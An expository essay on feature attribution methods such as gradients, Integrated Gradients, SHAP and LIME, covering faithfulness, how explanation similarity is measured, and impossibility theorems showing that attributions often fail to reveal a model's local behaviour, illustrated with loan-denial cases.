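# Using explanations as a proxy for model behaviour: when feature attributions can stand in for a model's reasoning

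## What attribution methods compute and what they are asked to show

A feature attribution is a set of scores, one for each part of a model's input, meant to measure how much that part contributed to the model's output. The parts might be the entries on a loan application, the words of a film review or the pixels of a photograph. Most attributions are post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the model has been trained. People want them because the most accurate models, especially neural networks and large collections of decision trees, are too complicated to read directly. Developers use attributions to find bugs and choose between models, and lenders can use them to tell applicants why they were turned down. These uses often treat the scores as a record of how the model reasons, although an attribution is defined only as a measure of each part's contribution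 to the output.

### A refused loan

Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, trained a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) on 800 loan applications from 1970s Germany and kept another 200 for testing. One applicant in the test group wanted 5,096 Deutschmarks over 48 months. The forest's predicted probability of bad credit risk was 70%, far above the 25% cut-off, so the application was denied. The researchers then computed SHAP values, one of the four kinds of attribution defined below, and gave the three largest to the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6, along with the applicant's details, to write a letter explaining the decision. According to the letter, the length of the loan was "the single strongest driver of the denial", a low checking account balance came second, and the applicant's credit history had helped slightly.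 The letter advised asking for a shorter loan, ideally closer to 18 months, the average among approved applicants.

This letter is invented, but it's a good example of how people read attributions, because it combines three kinds of claim. The first is the arithmetic claim that, relative to some starting point, loan length accounts for more of this applicant's score than any other entry. The second is about what happened inside the forest. The third is the advice at the end, which is a prediction about a different application, one for 18 months. The SHAP calculation establishes only the first. Anyone with access to the forest could test the advice in a second by changing 48 to 18 and running the model again, but the procedure that produced the letter doesn't include this test. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of people who read too much into explanations, gave participants a similar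 case. They saw feature importances for a declined applicant and answered questions about what he could do next, with "Cannot tell from this explanation" among the options.

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must by law state its principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". In its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the bureau also warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The bureau withdrew that circular in May 2025, but the underlying rule still stands, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega note in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026).

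### Four methods

Write $f(x)$ for the model's score on an input $x$, and $x_i$ for the $i$-th feature. The simplest attribution is the input gradient:

$$\text{Grad}_i(x)=\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast the score would change if feature $i$ changed slightly and all other features stayed fixed. It has no baseline, or reference input against which to measure a contribution. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied it to image classifiers and justified it as a local approximation, in which the score near a given image is roughly a weighted sum of pixels, with the gradient as the weights. Their saliency maps show the size of each weight but not its sign. They also used the maps to locate objects, and got a 46.4% error rate in a 2013 contest without training on object locations (the winner, which did, got 29.9%).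 Large gradients therefore tend to fall on or near the object, but this does not establish that the network is "looking at" high-gradient pixels, as the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) puts it.

A tiny change to an input can also leave the output unchanged when a larger change would alter it. A random forest's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the method would be of no use to the loan applicant. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a neural network example. The function $f(x)=1-\max(1-x,0)$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, even though lowering $x$ to 0 would change the output from 1 to 0.

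Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The suggested baseline is a black picture for images and, for text, an all-zero vector in place of the words' numerical codes. The method measures how much of the change in output builds up through feature $i$ along the straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the input $x$. The scores sum exactly to $f(x)-f(x')$, a property called completeness, and in the flat example the single feature correctly gets the full 1. Because each score includes the factor $(x_i-x'_i)$, a black pixel scores zero against a black baseline, however much the network's answer depends on its being black.

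SHAP borrows from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value is a rule for dividing a joint payoff among players. In the version that Lundberg and Lee (2017) set out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the features are the players. Start from knowing nothing about the input, reveal its features one at a time, and note how far the model's expected output moves when feature $i$ comes to light. Then average over every possible order of revealing:

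$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\Big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\Big],\qquad v(S)=E[f(z)\mid z_S=x_S]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $S$ the set already revealed. The baseline is a distribution of inputs, and the starting point is the model's average output $E[f(z)]$. SHAP measures how much learning the value of feature $i$ changes the expected output, on average. For a linear model with independent features, this reduces to $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$, the feature's weight times the difference between its value and its average.

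The attributions depend on how the expectation in that formula is computed. Suppose the model is $f(x)=x_1$, and a second feature $x_2$ always equals $x_1$ in the data. Learning $x_2$ then tells you the output as surely as learning $x_1$ does, so each feature gets half the credit, even though the model ignores $x_2$. The attribution is therefore partly a description of the data. Lundberg and Lee also describe a common shortcut that treats the features as independent. Under the shortcut, $x_2$ correctly gets zero, but the calculation runs the model on combinations of values that never occur together, so the result depends on how the model behaves on inputs it was never trained for.

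LIME, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fits a simple imitation of the model around a single input. The procedure switches off random parts of the input, runs the model on each altered copy, gives more weight to copies that remain close to the original, and fits a short linear formula $g$ to the results:

$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\ \sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z)-g(z')\big)^2+\Omega(g),\qquad \pi_x(z)=e^{-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2}$$

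Here $z'$ is a string of ones and zeros recording which parts are still on, $D$ is a distance, $\sigma$ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance, and $\Omega$ caps the number of features in the formula. The baseline defines what "off" means, such as deleting a word or painting an image patch grey. The attribution is the list of coefficients in $g$, which measure how much the presence of each part matters to a linear approximation of the model near $x$. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no pattern of greyed-out patches will reveal this. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME's regression recovers Shapley values under one particular choice of weights, with no cap on the number of features.

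Attribution methods can disagree even about very simple functions. Sundararajan and colleagues take $f=\min(x_1,x_2)$ with the baseline at $(0,0)$ and the input at $(1,3)$. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because it is the smaller value and so determines the minimum. Shapley averaging gives each feature half, because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for one answer over the other "somewhat subjective", which seems right.

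The baseline matters at least as much as the method. *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (Nair, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure developed at the US bank Wells Fargo. It uses Baseline Shapley, a variant that compares the refused applicant with one reference applicant who would pass. The reference could be someone near the top on every measure, someone at the median, or the nearest point at which this applicant would have got the loan. Any feature on which the two applicants agree scores exactly zero. If the German applicant's reference had also asked for 48 months, loan length would have dropped off the list of reasons. The scores add up exactly whichever reference is used. As *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) also points out about refusal reasons, this shows that the scores account for the whole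 of the chosen comparison, but not that the comparison was appropriate.

### Measuring how alike two explanations are

Researchers commonly use four measures of similarity to compare explanations across models. Let $a$ and $b$ be two attributions over the same $n$ features.

Spearman rank correlation compares only the order of the scores. With $d_i$ the difference between feature $i$'s rank in $a$ and its rank in $b$, and no ties,

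$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. Cosine similarity treats the attributions as arrows and measures the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$$

Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring features that the two lists $a$ and $b$ have in common, $|S_k(a)\cap S_k(b)|/k$, where $S_k$ is the set of the $k$ highest-scoring features in a list.

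Cosine similarity, rank correlation and top-k overlap can give very different results for the same pair of explanations. Suppose loan length, account balance, loan amount and credit history have attribution scores of (10, 1, 2, 3) in one loan model and (10, 3, 2, 1) in another. The cosine similarity is 0.96 because loan length's score is much larger than the others, but the rank correlation is only 0.2. The top-1 overlap is 1 and the top-2 overlap is 0.5. If one model's scores are the exact negatives of the other's, their cosine similarity is −1, but taking absolute values first, as saliency maps do, makes the two explanations identical.

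For heat maps over images there is also the structural similarity index, SSIM. It slides a small window over both maps and compares their average brightness ($\mu$), their contrast ($\sigma^2$) and the way they vary together ($\sigma_{ab}$):

$$\text{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+c_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+c_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+c_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+c_2)}$$

The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero, and the final score is the average over all windows. Unlike the other measures, SSIM depends on where pixels are relative to each other. But a window that is blank in both maps scores 1, the maximum, so two sparse heat maps can score as similar mostly because of their empty backgrounds.

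### What an explanation might stand in for

An attribution could serve as a proxy for at least three things, and the evidence for one doesn't carry over to the others.

A model's behaviour is the outputs it gives on some set of inputs, which must be specified. The set could be the test data, inputs close to a given one, or all possible inputs. Two loan models can agree on every application in a test set and still disagree when the term of a 48-month loan is changed to 18 months.

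A model's reasoning process is the internal computation that produces its output. Two models can produce the same outputs through different computations, just as two programs can sort every list correctly using different algorithms. A catalogue of evaluation methods from the German research centre DFKI notes that a simple surrogate, trained to copy a complicated model, can predict about as well without relying on the same reasoning. The typical check in the catalogue is to compute attributions for both models and compare their top features.

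That check is limited because all four methods above depend only on $f$ as a mathematical function. Leaving aside LIME's random sampling, two networks that agree on every possible input get the same scores, however different their wiring. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and require it of any good method. The requirement is sensible if the aim is to describe what the function does. But it also means that a difference in exact scores, with the baseline held fixed, shows no more about the networks' wiring than that their functions differ somewhere, possibly only on inputs that nobody will ever see.

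Latent knowledge is information a model holds internally that may not show in its outputs. For example, a neural network trained on loan applications with the applicant's sex removed might still encode sex in its inner layers, inferred from occupation and other entries. An attribution for the loan score assigns no value to sex, because sex isn't an input. If the encoded information never affects the score, the attribution won't reflect it at all.

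Much of the practical use of attributions consists of three inferences. Let $f$ and $g$ be two models, and $D$ a stated set of inputs.

- If the attributions of $f$ and $g$ are similar on $D$, the models behave similarly, on $D$ or more widely.
- If $f$ and $g$ behave similarly on $D$, their attributions on $D$ are similar.
- If the attributions differ on $D$, the models reason differently.

Someone who approves a new model because its attributions match those of a trusted one is inferring similar behaviour from similar explanations. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) points out that this inference must have exceptions, because two different models that share an attribution can always be found. The open question is how often it fails for models that people train in practice. A related problem arises when researchers explain an open model in place of a closed one, and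 *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) examines when such an explanation is valid evidence about the closed model's mechanism.

A common test of explanation methods assumes that models that behave similarly should have similar explanations. Researchers train several models on the same data and check whether their attributions agree. DFKI lists this test but warns that different architectures may learn distinct, equally valid rationales, so disagreement does not necessarily mean the explanation method is at fault.

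The best-known example of inferring different reasoning from different explanations comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who compared classifiers that sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One had 94% accuracy on held-out posts, but LIME traced its predictions to words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. Ribeiro and colleagues judged the competing classifier the better model, although it was less accurate on the held-out posts. The example is convincing partly because the words LIME identified could be checked against the training data without relying on LIME. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class, so there was a spurious signal for a classifier to learn.

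### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation can convince its reader and still be wrong about the model. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use "plausibility" for how convincing an explanation is to people and "faithfulness" for how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. They object that researchers often confuse the two. Their concern applies, for example, to a judge who consults a model that predicts reoffending. If the judge mistakes a plausible explanation for the model's actual reasoning, the result may be worse than having no explanation.

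Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. Showing that users perform better with explanations than without doesn't establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

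Van den Bulck and colleagues rate the loan letter as fully faithful because it matches the SHAP values. They don't test whether the SHAP values match the forest's reasoning. Some letters also fail to match the SHAP values. For the same dataset, the smaller model GPT-4o mini put the right feature first in 90% of its letters to men and 65% of its letters to women. The researchers trace the gap to the model's tendency to put the state of the checking account first. The account sounds like something a bank would care about, so these letters can be plausible even when they are not faithful to the SHAP values.

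### The assumptions behind tests of faithfulness

Nobody can see a model's reasoning process, so the faithfulness of an explanation cannot be checked by direct comparison. Jacovi and Goldberg reviewed the literature and found that existing tests of faithfulness rest on three assumptions. They described these assumptions and left the debate over their merits for later.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. One corollary is that an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for models that make the same decisions. Another is that an explanation that is itself a small model, such as a decision tree, is unfaithful if it makes different decisions from the model it explains. Researchers have used the first corollary in the dispute over attention weights, by training models that copy another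 model's predictions but yield different explanations.

The weak half of this assumption is that models with the same predictions also share the same reasoning. This is hard to believe when "same predictions" means agreement on a test set, and the surrogates in DFKI's catalogue are a counterexample. It still matters because it makes two of the inferences above equivalent. If predictions and reasoning always go together, "different explanations mean different reasoning" is another way of saying "similar behaviour means similar explanations". Without the assumption, the two inferences are distinct. When two models then have matching predictions but clashing attributions, the attribution method may be unfaithful, or it may be correctly showing that the models reach the same answers in different ways.

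The prediction assumption says that, on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that because the explanation serves as a proxy for the reasoning, the constraints on one should apply to the other. A typical test adds a constant shift to the input that leaves the decision unchanged and checks whether the explanation changes. Such tests are better at showing that a method is unfaithful than at showing that it is faithful, which would take an enormous number of checks. They are also hard to apply to text, which can't be changed by tiny amounts. The assumption also seems doubtful near a cut-off. If a lender's cut-off is 25%, applicants at 24.9% and 25.1% get opposite decisions from what may be almost the same computation.

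The linearity assumption is that some parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others, and that their contributions are independent of each other. It implies that heat maps can be faithful under certain circumstances. Tests based on this assumption erase the parts with the highest scores, which should change the decision, or those with the lowest scores, which should not.

Independence is a strong assumption for a modern model. Shanklin and colleagues give an example involving refused loans. A short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to the log-odds of default (a rescaled probability), but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently. Baseline Shapley splits the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each feature, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries.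 Yet correcting either the short history or the heavy credit use would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. The scores correctly divide the total, but they are misleading as advice because a single number per feature can't show that two features have an effect only in combination.

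### Why grade faithfulness

Under assumptions like these, it is easy to find a case where any method fails, and by 2020 much of the literature consisted of such cases. Jacovi and Goldberg think this is unproductive. An explanation approximates the reasoning process, so it must lose information and will be wrong on some inputs. They call a perfectly faithful explanation a "unicorn". In practice, a method only needs to be faithful enough for a given use, and they see two ways of grading that. The first is by model and task, since a method might be good enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. The second is by region of the input space, so that someone could trust a method on certain kinds of input, or even on one particular decision, without trusting it everywhere.

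The case for grading explanations seems sound, because users need to know how often explanations fail, not just that they can. But grading requires a scale, which Jacovi and Goldberg left as a challenge to the field, and the scales proposed since don't always agree. Shanklin and colleagues show that three standard measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of these measures are sufficiency, which checks whether the model keeps its prediction when it sees only the parts the explanation picked out, and comprehensiveness, which checks whether the prediction changes when those parts are removed. If either of two words is enough for the model to classify a review as positive, an explanation that names just one of them scores well on sufficiency and badly on comprehensiveness.

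Shanklin and colleagues trace this to the attribution itself, which doesn't specify how it should be read. The same list of numbers could be a forecast of how the score will change, a ranking of the features, or a selection of the few that matter, and each reading needs a different test. The German applicant's letter could correctly rank loan length first and still be wrong that an 18-month loan would have a better chance.

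## What can be proved about explanations and behaviour

### Identical scores for different computations

One network might compute $(x_1+x_2)^2$ by adding its two inputs and squaring the sum, while another might square each input separately and then add $2x_1x_2$. The two networks give the same output for every input, so implementation invariance requires a method to give them the same attributions. The input gradient meets this requirement because of the chain rule. The gradient for $x_1$ works out as $2(x_1+x_2)$ in the first network and $2x_1+2x_2$ in the second, which are equal. Therefore, none of the four methods defined earlier can show which of the two computations a network carries out, even with attributions for every input.

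A few methods can give different scores to networks that compute the same function. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) names DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both pass credit backwards through a network one layer at a time. They use finite steps in place of gradients, and the chain rule doesn't generally hold for finite steps. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that a relative of Integrated Gradients no longer guarantees equal scores for such networks if its path from the baseline depends on the network's parameters. Scores from these methods carry some information about a network's wiring, but they don't give a readable account of it. As Sundararajan and colleagues note, a network with spare parameters can learn the same function with different parameter settings, depending on where training started,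 and the scores would then differ for a reason that doesn't matter to users.

### Two models and two data points

Suppose a dataset contains only the inputs $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, equally often. Model A outputs $x_1$ and model B outputs $x_2$. They are prediction-equivalent on this dataset, meaning they give the same prediction for every input in it.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Output at (0,0) | 0 | 0 |
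| Output at (1,1) | 1 | 1 |
| SHAP at (1,1), breaking the correlation | (0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| SHAP at (1,1), conditioning on the data | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Output at (1,0) | 1 | 0 |

SHAP's original definition conditions on the data, while the shortcut breaks the correlation by treating the features as independent. Model A's average output is 0.5. Under the shortcut, only revealing $x_1$ raises the output to 1, so $x_1$ gets credit for the whole increase of 0.5. With conditioning, whichever feature is revealed first raises the output to 1, so each feature gets half of the increase, or 0.25. The same reasoning applies to model B.

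With the correlation broken, two models that behave identically on all the data get attributions with a cosine similarity of zero. With conditioning, their attributions are identical on all the data, even though the models give opposite answers at $(1,0)$. A user who wants similar behaviour to imply similar explanations would therefore prefer conditioning, while one who wants similar explanations to imply similar behaviour on new inputs would prefer breaking the correlation.

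Researchers have disagreed about which version is right. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue for breaking the correlation because they see dropping a feature as an intervention on the model, which shouldn't change beliefs about the other features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice depends on the purpose. For loan applicants who want to change a decision, the version that breaks the correlation was the better guide to changing the model's output. For biologists looking for the genes behind an outcome, the conditional version recovered more of the true features when the model itself used only a few. Choosing by purpose seems more sensible, since applicants need to know how the model behaves, while biologists are using it to learn about the genes themselves.

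However, breaking the correlation separates A from B only by running them on inputs such as $(1,0)$, which never occur in the data. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this problem. It calls an explanation informative if, on a random sample of inputs, the explanation rules out some pattern of predictions that the prediction at the explained point had left possible. SHAP with the correlation broken is completely uninformative for functions that are constant on each cell of a grid and average to zero, when all the data lie on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$. If two such models agree at the explained point, altering one of them off the diagonal can make its SHAP values match the other's without changing any of its predictions on the data.

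### One attribution, opposite slopes

The second example has a single feature, so correlation between features can't explain the result. The functions $f(x)=x$ and $f(x)=3x-2x^2$ are both 0 at the baseline $x=0$ and 1 at the input $x=1$. Completeness requires the scores to add up to the difference between these two outputs, so every complete method gives the single feature an attribution of 1 in both models. Integrated Gradients, for instance, averages the slope $3-4x$ of the second function between 0 and 1 and gets 1.

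The two models behave in opposite ways near the input. Raising $x$ from 1 to 1.1 increases the first model's output from 1 to 1.1 and decreases the second's from 1 to 0.88. The second function peaks at 1.125 when $x=0.75$ and then falls, but the attribution measures only the net gain from the baseline. A zero score can mislead in the same way. The function $x-x^2$ is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so its attribution is 0, yet at $x=1$ it falls as fast as the first function rises.

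The gradients at $x=1$ are 1 and −1, so the simplest method gives the right answer here, while the more elaborate ones do not. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* quotes a study of cancer trials that draws the conclusion this example rules out. In that study, Liu and colleagues took a Shapley value near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

### The impossibility theorem

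*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques, Koh and Kim) shows that examples of this kind exist for practically any question about a feature's local effect. The paper treats reading an attribution as a statistical test. The reader wants to know how the output changes as feature $j$ moves within a distance $\delta$ of its present value. She has two candidate answers, $g^{(0)}$ and $g^{(1)}$; for example, the output might rise with the feature under the first and fall under the second. Using only the attribution, she accepts or rejects $g^{(0)}$. Specificity is her probability of accepting $g^{(0)}$ when it is true, and sensitivity is her probability of rejecting it when $g^{(1)}$ is true. Both are worst-case figures, each set by the least favourable model that fits the true answer.

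The theorem applies to any method that is complete and linear. With a baseline distribution $\mu$, completeness means that

$$\sum_j \Phi_j(f,\mu,x)=f(x)-E_{X\sim\mu}[f(X)]$$

where $\Phi_j$ is the attribution to feature $j$. Linearity here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions under mild smoothness requirements, and so does SHAP with the correlation broken. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for the conditional version but leave it unproved. The two-point example shows why it needs a separate proof, since model A has no term in $x_2$ at all and the conditional version still gives $x_2$ a score of 0.25.

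There are also two assumptions about the setting. Some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood in question, as a black picture or an average over the training data usually does. And the class of possible models must be rich enough to include functions that follow either candidate answer inside the neighbourhood and consist of straight pieces outside it. Neural networks of modest size, built from the standard ReLU units, can represent such functions exactly. Under these conditions, for every test that uses only the attribution,

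$$\text{Specificity}\le 1-\text{Sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the model and rejects $g^{(0)}$ with probability $\tau$ gets a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1-\tau$. A test based on the attribution is therefore not guaranteed to do better than random guessing. If it detects 90% of the cases where $g^{(1)}$ is true, it can't be guaranteed to be right more than 10% of the time when $g^{(0)}$ is true.

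The proof works by changing the model outside the neighbourhood of the input. In the example with baseline 0 and input 1, suppose the neighbourhood runs from 0.8 to 1.2. One model equals $x$ there and the other equals $2-x$, so one rises, the other falls, and both equal 1 at the input. The attribution for each is $1-f(0)$, and $f(0)$ can take any value because a straight line can connect it to the model's value at 0.8. Setting $f(0)=1$ makes the attribution zero for both models. When the baseline is a distribution, changing the slope of the line outside the neighbourhood changes the model's average output over the baseline, so the right slope can produce any attribution. Linearity reduces the case of many features to this one.

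The test now receives the same attribution, zero, for both models. If it rejects $g^{(0)}$ with probability $h$ in this case, its sensitivity is at most $h$ and its specificity at most $1-h$, which gives the inequality. Models with the same attribution can therefore differ in the behaviour the user is asking about, at the input she is asking about. The result covers recourse, where an applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature, and the detection of spurious signals, where a developer wants to know whether changing a feature affects the output at all.

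### A result about averages

A user might reasonably settle for being right about most models, so Bilodeau and colleagues also consider the simple family $f(x)=ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a standard normal distribution and the input at $x=1$. They compare the sign of the attribution with the sign of the slope. If the baseline averages zero and the average of its $n$-th power is between ½ and 1, the attribution is positive only when $a$ is above a threshold greater than 2. The slope is positive whenever $a$ exceeds $1/n$, which is at most ½. The two signs therefore disagree for every $a$ between ½ and 2, a range with probability about 28.6%. This gives the published result that the sign is wrong for at least a quarter of these models.

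The calculation requires the baseline to average zero, but the proposition as printed omits this condition. A baseline fixed at 0.9 with $n=2$ meets the printed condition but gives the wrong sign only about 1% of the time. The omission is small, but it shows how much the result depends on the baseline. A baseline close to the input makes the attribution behave more like a local slope.

### Ten networks per dataset

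Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained in the ordinary way. They used five tabular datasets (wine origins, credit approvals, chess outcomes, *E. coli* proteins and abalone ages) and three standard image datasets (MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10). For each dataset, they trained ten networks to similar accuracy from different random starting points and computed attributions for 20 test examples.

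To find the right answers, they moved one feature at a time through 20 values, up to 10% of its full range in either direction, and ran the network on each. In the recourse task, they used the signed attribution to predict whether raising the feature increased the output more than lowering it. In the spurious-feature task, they used the attribution's size to predict whether moving the feature changed the output more than 80% of comparable changes did. They repeated each test with 40 different cut-offs, so a poor result couldn't come from one badly chosen cut-off.

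SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. For Integrated Gradients, a baseline of zeros generally did worse than one with every feature at its minimum. On tabular data, three other, more local methods sometimes did much better: the plain gradient, LIME, and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. On image data, every method was close to chance. Bilodeau and colleagues suggest that networks trained on tabular data may be nearly linear, which would make the slope at one point a fair guide to the model's behaviour at nearby points.

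The results for tabular data are more damaging than those for images, because an applicant who reads a refusal letter wants to know about single features. The image results are harder to apply because each test covered one pixel, chosen from a random sample of ten, while people who use heat maps usually look at whole regions. The experiment didn't test whether methods can identify important regions, so a method that is useless for predicting the effect of a single pixel could still correctly show that a network relies on a watermark in the corner.

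### The freedom left by softmax

A classifier usually ends by computing one raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_C$ into probabilities:

$$p_i(x)=\frac{e^{z_i(x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(x)}}$$

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) considers adding the same function $g(x)$ to every logit. This multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by $e^{g(x)}$, which cancels, so every probability stays the same on every input. But the gradient of each logit changes by the gradient of $g$, and $g$ can be any differentiable function.

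Suppose a classifier has two classes with logits $2x_1$ and 0. Its probabilities depend only on $x_1$, and the gradient of the first logit is $(2,0)$. Adding $5x_2-2x_1$ to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, but the first logit becomes $5x_2$, with gradient $(0,5)$. The gradient now attributes the first logit entirely to $x_2$, which has no effect on the probabilities.

This is consistent with implementation invariance, because the two networks have the same probabilities but different logits, and the method was applied to the logits. But "the model's output" can mean either the logits or the probabilities, and the difference matters because many popular tools compute their maps from the logits. The added function doesn't affect gradients of the probabilities or of the training loss.

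Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied the trick to VGG19, a widely used image classifier. They increased every logit by ten times the total activity at the top-left position of the last pooling layer. They then ran Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from gradients at a late layer. When they computed the maps from the logits, the highlighted area in a picture with a football moved from the ball to the top-left corner. The same corner lit up for a different class and for a picture of a dog. Maps computed from the probabilities stayed the same. Further training wouldn't remove the alteration, because the added term doesn't affect the error that training reduces. Lerma and Lucas point out that anyone with access to a model repository could make such a change and that users would have trouble noticing it.

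Switching to probabilities solves this problem, but it doesn't fix gradients in general. Srinivas and Fleuret also show that adding a rapid ripple, $\epsilon\sin(mx)$, changes the loss by at most $\epsilon$ but can change its slope by as much as $m\epsilon$ for each feature. With $\epsilon=0.001$ and $m=10{,}000$, the loss changes by at most 0.001, while the slope can change by 10. So two models can have nearly the same outputs on all inputs but very different gradients.

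### Do worst cases bind ordinary models?

Nobody trains a model by choosing a line's slope to make SHAP fail or by adding a ripple to the loss, and training may never produce the models used in any of these constructions. This objection is stronger because specificity and sensitivity are defined so that one such model is enough to ruin the score. A test that worked on 999 of every 1,000 networks that people train could still score no better than random guessing.

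Bilodeau and colleagues accept part of this. They write that the theory leaves open whether structure from the data or the training procedure helps in practice, which is why they ran experiments. They also argue that their counterexamples are simple functions that networks can easily represent, and that there are infinitely many of them. This shows that training could produce such models, but not how often it does. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), which proves similar results about images designed to show what a network's units respond to, leaves the frequency as an open problem. Solving it would take a detailed understanding of which functions training finds on realistic data, and nobody has that.

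*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) shows that giving each feature one score can fail even for extremely simple functions with just one group of correlated features. It contrasts this impossibility result with Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, and also proves a positive result for scores given to groups of features. A theorem in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) shows that models of different kinds can agree in their predictions but differ in their attributions.

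Ordinary training seems to give gradients some structure. Srinivas and Fleuret cite earlier work in which pixels with large gradients helped to predict how a network responds to larger changes, which would be surprising if the gradients were arbitrary. They argue that a logit can also serve as an estimate of how typical an image is of its class, and that gradients look sensible when this hidden estimate fits the real data. To test this, they trained networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and pushed the estimate closer to the data or further away. They then replaced the pixels ranked least important in each gradient map and measured how well the network kept its accuracy. Accuracy held up best with maps from the networks whose estimate was closer to the data.

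In a second experiment, they used all the maps to choose pixels for the same standard network. Maps from the networks with the better estimates identified the standard network's unimportant pixels more accurately than its own gradients did. This makes it harder to treat a map as a record of one model's reasoning. A map from one network can predict well what another will ignore, presumably because both have learned about the same photographs.

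Günther and colleagues' proofs have a similar weakness to the other worst-case results. Under their definition, a gradient is fully informative about a linear function once the user also knows the prediction. If invisible ripples are added to the linear functions, the gradient becomes completely uninformative, because it could be changed at the explained point without changing the predictions on any given sample. This standard is severe because it counts only the models the user can exclude with certainty, and they leave a version based on high probability for later work. They also say that explanations can be useful rules of thumb for debugging and exploring data.

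The reply is therefore fair as a limit on the theorems, but it doesn't justify inferring a model's local behaviour from an attribution. The proofs show that completeness and linearity don't justify that inference, so anyone who makes it is relying on some further fact about the trained model and should be able to state it. In the one set of experiments designed to match the theorem, whatever properties the models gained from training did little to improve the results of SHAP and Integrated Gradients.

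### When the inference succeeds

Linear models are the easy case. If $f(x)=w\cdot x+b$, the gradient is $w$ everywhere, so two linear models with the same gradient and the same prediction at one point are the same model. SHAP gives each feature its weight times the difference between its value and its average, so a user who knows the averages can recover the weight of any feature that isn't exactly at its average. A feature at its average scores zero whatever its weight.

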